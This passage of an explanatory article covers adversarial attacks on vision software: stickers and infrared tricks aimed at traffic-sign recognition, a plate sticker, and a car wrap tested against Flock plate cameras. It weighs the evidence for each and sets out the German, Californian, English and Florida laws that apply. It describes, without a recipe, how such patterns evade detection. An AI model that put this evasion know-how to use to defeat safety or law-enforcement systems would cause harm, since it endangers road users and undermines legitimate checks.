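Most of the safeguards the study proposes are inexpensive. Hand-written rules can reject some of the model's answers, such as a speed limit that doesn't exist in the country. Regular retraining can limit how long an attack works, since a pattern built for last year's model may fail on this year's. The study also suggests that the company check a random sample of the model's answers by hand.

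Nobody has counted how many signs people tamper with to fool cars, and random checks would help fill that gap. If inspectors examined 3,000 randomly chosen signs and found no such tampering, they could be 95% confident that it affected fewer than about one in 1,000 signs overall. Random checks would reveal a common problem, but finding a rare one would take far too many inspections.

### The missing crime

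As of early December 2026, no publicly confirmed crime has involved a computed attack on a car's sign recognition. The known cases are tests by researchers and security companies.

The lack of reported cases is decent evidence that criminal sign attacks are uncommon. Researchers have been publishing such attacks since 2017, security companies look for them, and a crash caused by one would make international news.

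The lack of confirmed attacks is much weaker evidence that none has ever happened. The Haldensleben forgery came to light in connection with a speed camera and hundreds of cases that drivers could dispute. If a sticker makes one model of car display the wrong limit, its drivers will probably blame the car, which already gets limits wrong fairly often. Road workers who remove the sticker will take it for graffiti. To confirm an attack, someone would have to keep the sign, obtain the car's software and test the software on the sign, and nobody does that after an ordinary speeding fine.

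### Plates: the contest that is already under way

Drivers who want to avoid cameras have a clearer motive than people who tamper with signs, because each unread plate can save them a fine or a toll. Their older methods include reflective coatings, covers that hide characters, and devices that flip the plate out of sight. A coating can change how much of a plate reader's infrared light the plate reflects, so that the characters no longer stand out from the background.

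The weakness of these methods is that they damage or conceal something a police officer can check. An officer can find a flipping mechanism by stopping the car, and can see from the next lane that a plate is missing characters.

In 2025, Benn Jordan, an American musician and engineer, demonstrated a less obvious method, a clear sticker that adds small dots to the plate but leaves it easy for people to read. According to Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras*, the software often fails to recognise the object as a plate and so doesn't record it, which makes this a hiding attack. In a later article on a different device, Carscoops described the sticker as scrambling the software's attempt to find and read the characters, which could also mean that the camera records a wrong number.

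Neither article gives an attack success rate or an independent test, so "often" could mean almost anything.

The usefulness of such a sticker also depends on whether a person looks at the pictures. A speed camera triggered by radar takes a photograph whether or not software finds a plate, and a clerk can type in the number. A camera that logs all passing traffic takes far too many pictures for clerks to check, so if its software misses a plate, no clerk corrects the error.

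### Wrapping a whole car

The American company Flock Safety supplies cameras of the second kind, many of them to police forces. Its system also records a vehicle's make, model, colour, body style, damage, roof racks and stickers, so hiding the plate doesn't necessarily hide the car. The security researcher Bill Swearingen therefore set out to stop the camera from recognising the car at all.

Swearingen's project, noRecognition, uses AI to generate patterns that confuse vision software. In August 2026, at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas, Swearingen drove a 2009 Toyota Yaris covered in one of these patterns past a Flock camera. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* reports, based on Swearingen's account to TechCrunch, that the camera saw the car but did not classify it as a car.

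Swearingen said the project had run about 31 million tests beforehand. At one test a second, that would take 359 days without a break, so nearly all of them must have been run on a computer. The number of tests is weak evidence of how well the wrap works, since a search that long will almost certainly find a pattern that works against the software it is tested on. Driving past a real camera is the more important test, and Carscoops points out that this was a single demonstration.

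A fuller account appeared in September. Donut Media, a maker of car videos, tested the idea on a Yaris together with noRecognition, as described in Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock’s Cameras*. The results were much less impressive:

- **No wrap:** the camera's software was more than 90% confident that it was looking at a vehicle.
- **Bodywork wrapped:** the camera still detected the car, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect.
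- **Windows wrapped as well:** the camera did not trigger, but the wrap blocked the driver's view through the windows.

The software apparently also used cues such as the wheels and the car's heat. An attacker who removes one cue still has to deal with the others, as with the phantom detector GhostBusters.

The two accounts are not independent. Donut Media had also presented the car at Def Con, so the video may show the same work or even the same car. The pattern's maker took part in both and has an interest in the outcome, because noRecognition also produces patterns for clothing. There is no figure for how many times the car passed the camera in each condition. The failures are more credible than the success, because nobody involved had a reason to exaggerate them.

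Even a wrap that worked would have to work at every camera the car passed. If a car passes ten cameras crossing a city and each misses it 80% of the time, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. This assumes the misses are independent, which they wouldn't quite be if all the cameras ran the same software. A single detection would be unusually informative, because the system records distinctive markings and there may be no other car in the state that looks like this one, which would also make it easy for people to spot.

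The camera company can also respond after the event by adding pictures of a wrap to its training data and sending out an update. Someone who has paid for the wrap can't easily change it. This matches the case in the earlier toll-camera game where the driver had to commit first and lost. A small sticker is cheaper to replace, so its user could keep up with the updates for longer.

An operator who keeps the original footage could search it again with the improved software. It is unclear whether that is possible here. At Def Con the camera reportedly recorded the Yaris without classifying it, but Swearingen told Donut Media that the camera saves a photograph only when its software detects a car with enough confidence.

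The wrap and the sticker show that one person with a computer can now attempt what used to take a research group, but not that ordinary drivers can buy reliable protection from plate readers. Covers and flipping devices are still simpler for someone who only wants to avoid a toll. So far, the people most interested in computed patterns seem to be privacy campaigners and hobbyists who want to show that it can be done.

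### What the law covers

Most laws on road signs and number plates date from a time when only people read the signs and plates. They usually forbid doing something to an object, such as removing a sign or covering a plate. A computed attack may leave the object in place and readable to people, so whether it is an offence may depend on how the law is worded.

German police are investigating the Haldensleben forgery as two possible offences. The first is the unauthorised exercise of official powers, since only the authorities may set a speed limit, and it carries a fine or up to two years in prison. The second is dangerous interference with road traffic, which carries up to five years, but the police would have to prove that the sign created a specific danger. Without a crash or near miss, the fact that hundreds of drivers did up to 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone may not be enough to prove this.

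The first offence fits a forged sign well but a computed sticker poorly, because people still see the official limit on a genuine sign with a pattern stuck to it, so whoever put it there is not obviously pretending to be a public authority. The second offence seems to fit the sticker better, provided that a car reacts dangerously and prosecutors can trace the reaction to the sticker.

California's vehicle code more simply forbids attaching any material to an official traffic sign without authority, so a sticker is illegal even if everyone can read the sign. An infrared beam attaches nothing to the sign, and although the code bans infrared transmitters that change traffic lights, which people were already using when legislators wrote the ban, a lamp that changes how a sign looks to a camera is a different device.

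In England and Wales, the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence, with a maximum sentence of seven years, to interfere directly or indirectly with traffic equipment if a reasonable person would find the danger obvious. "Indirectly" could plausibly cover a beam of light. A few harmless-looking stickers might not strike a reasonable person as dangerous, but the court must also take into account what the accused knew. Someone who had tested the pattern on a car would find it hard to claim that the danger wasn't obvious.

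In *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, which review the law in Great Britain, recommended new rules for self-driving cars. Their summary (2022) has a section on wrongful interference, which covers tampering with a vehicle's mechanism and, for England and Wales, an aggravated form of the offence of causing danger to road users. This approach builds on the existing offence and doesn't require a definition of an adversarial pattern, which would soon be out of date.

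Florida has gone furthest in protecting cameras' ability to read license plates. Its recent plate law covers "any manual, electronic, or mechanical device" that interferes with a plate's legibility, visibility from an angle or detectability, or with the ability to record any of its features. Jordan's sticker leaves the plate legible to people but, if it works as described, interferes with detection and recording. Carscoops concludes that a driver who uses one could go to jail.

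Louis Rossmann, who campaigns for the right to repair electronic devices, objects that Florida's law criminalises tools for challenging surveillance even when people can still identify the car and nobody has used it in a crime. A law based on the effect on a machine can also catch researchers who test a camera's weaknesses on their own cars, though it is unclear whether Florida's legislators intended that. An exemption for authorised testing would protect researchers but would not resolve Rossmann's wider objection, since drivers who used such tools only to stop cameras logging their every journey would still be breaking the law.
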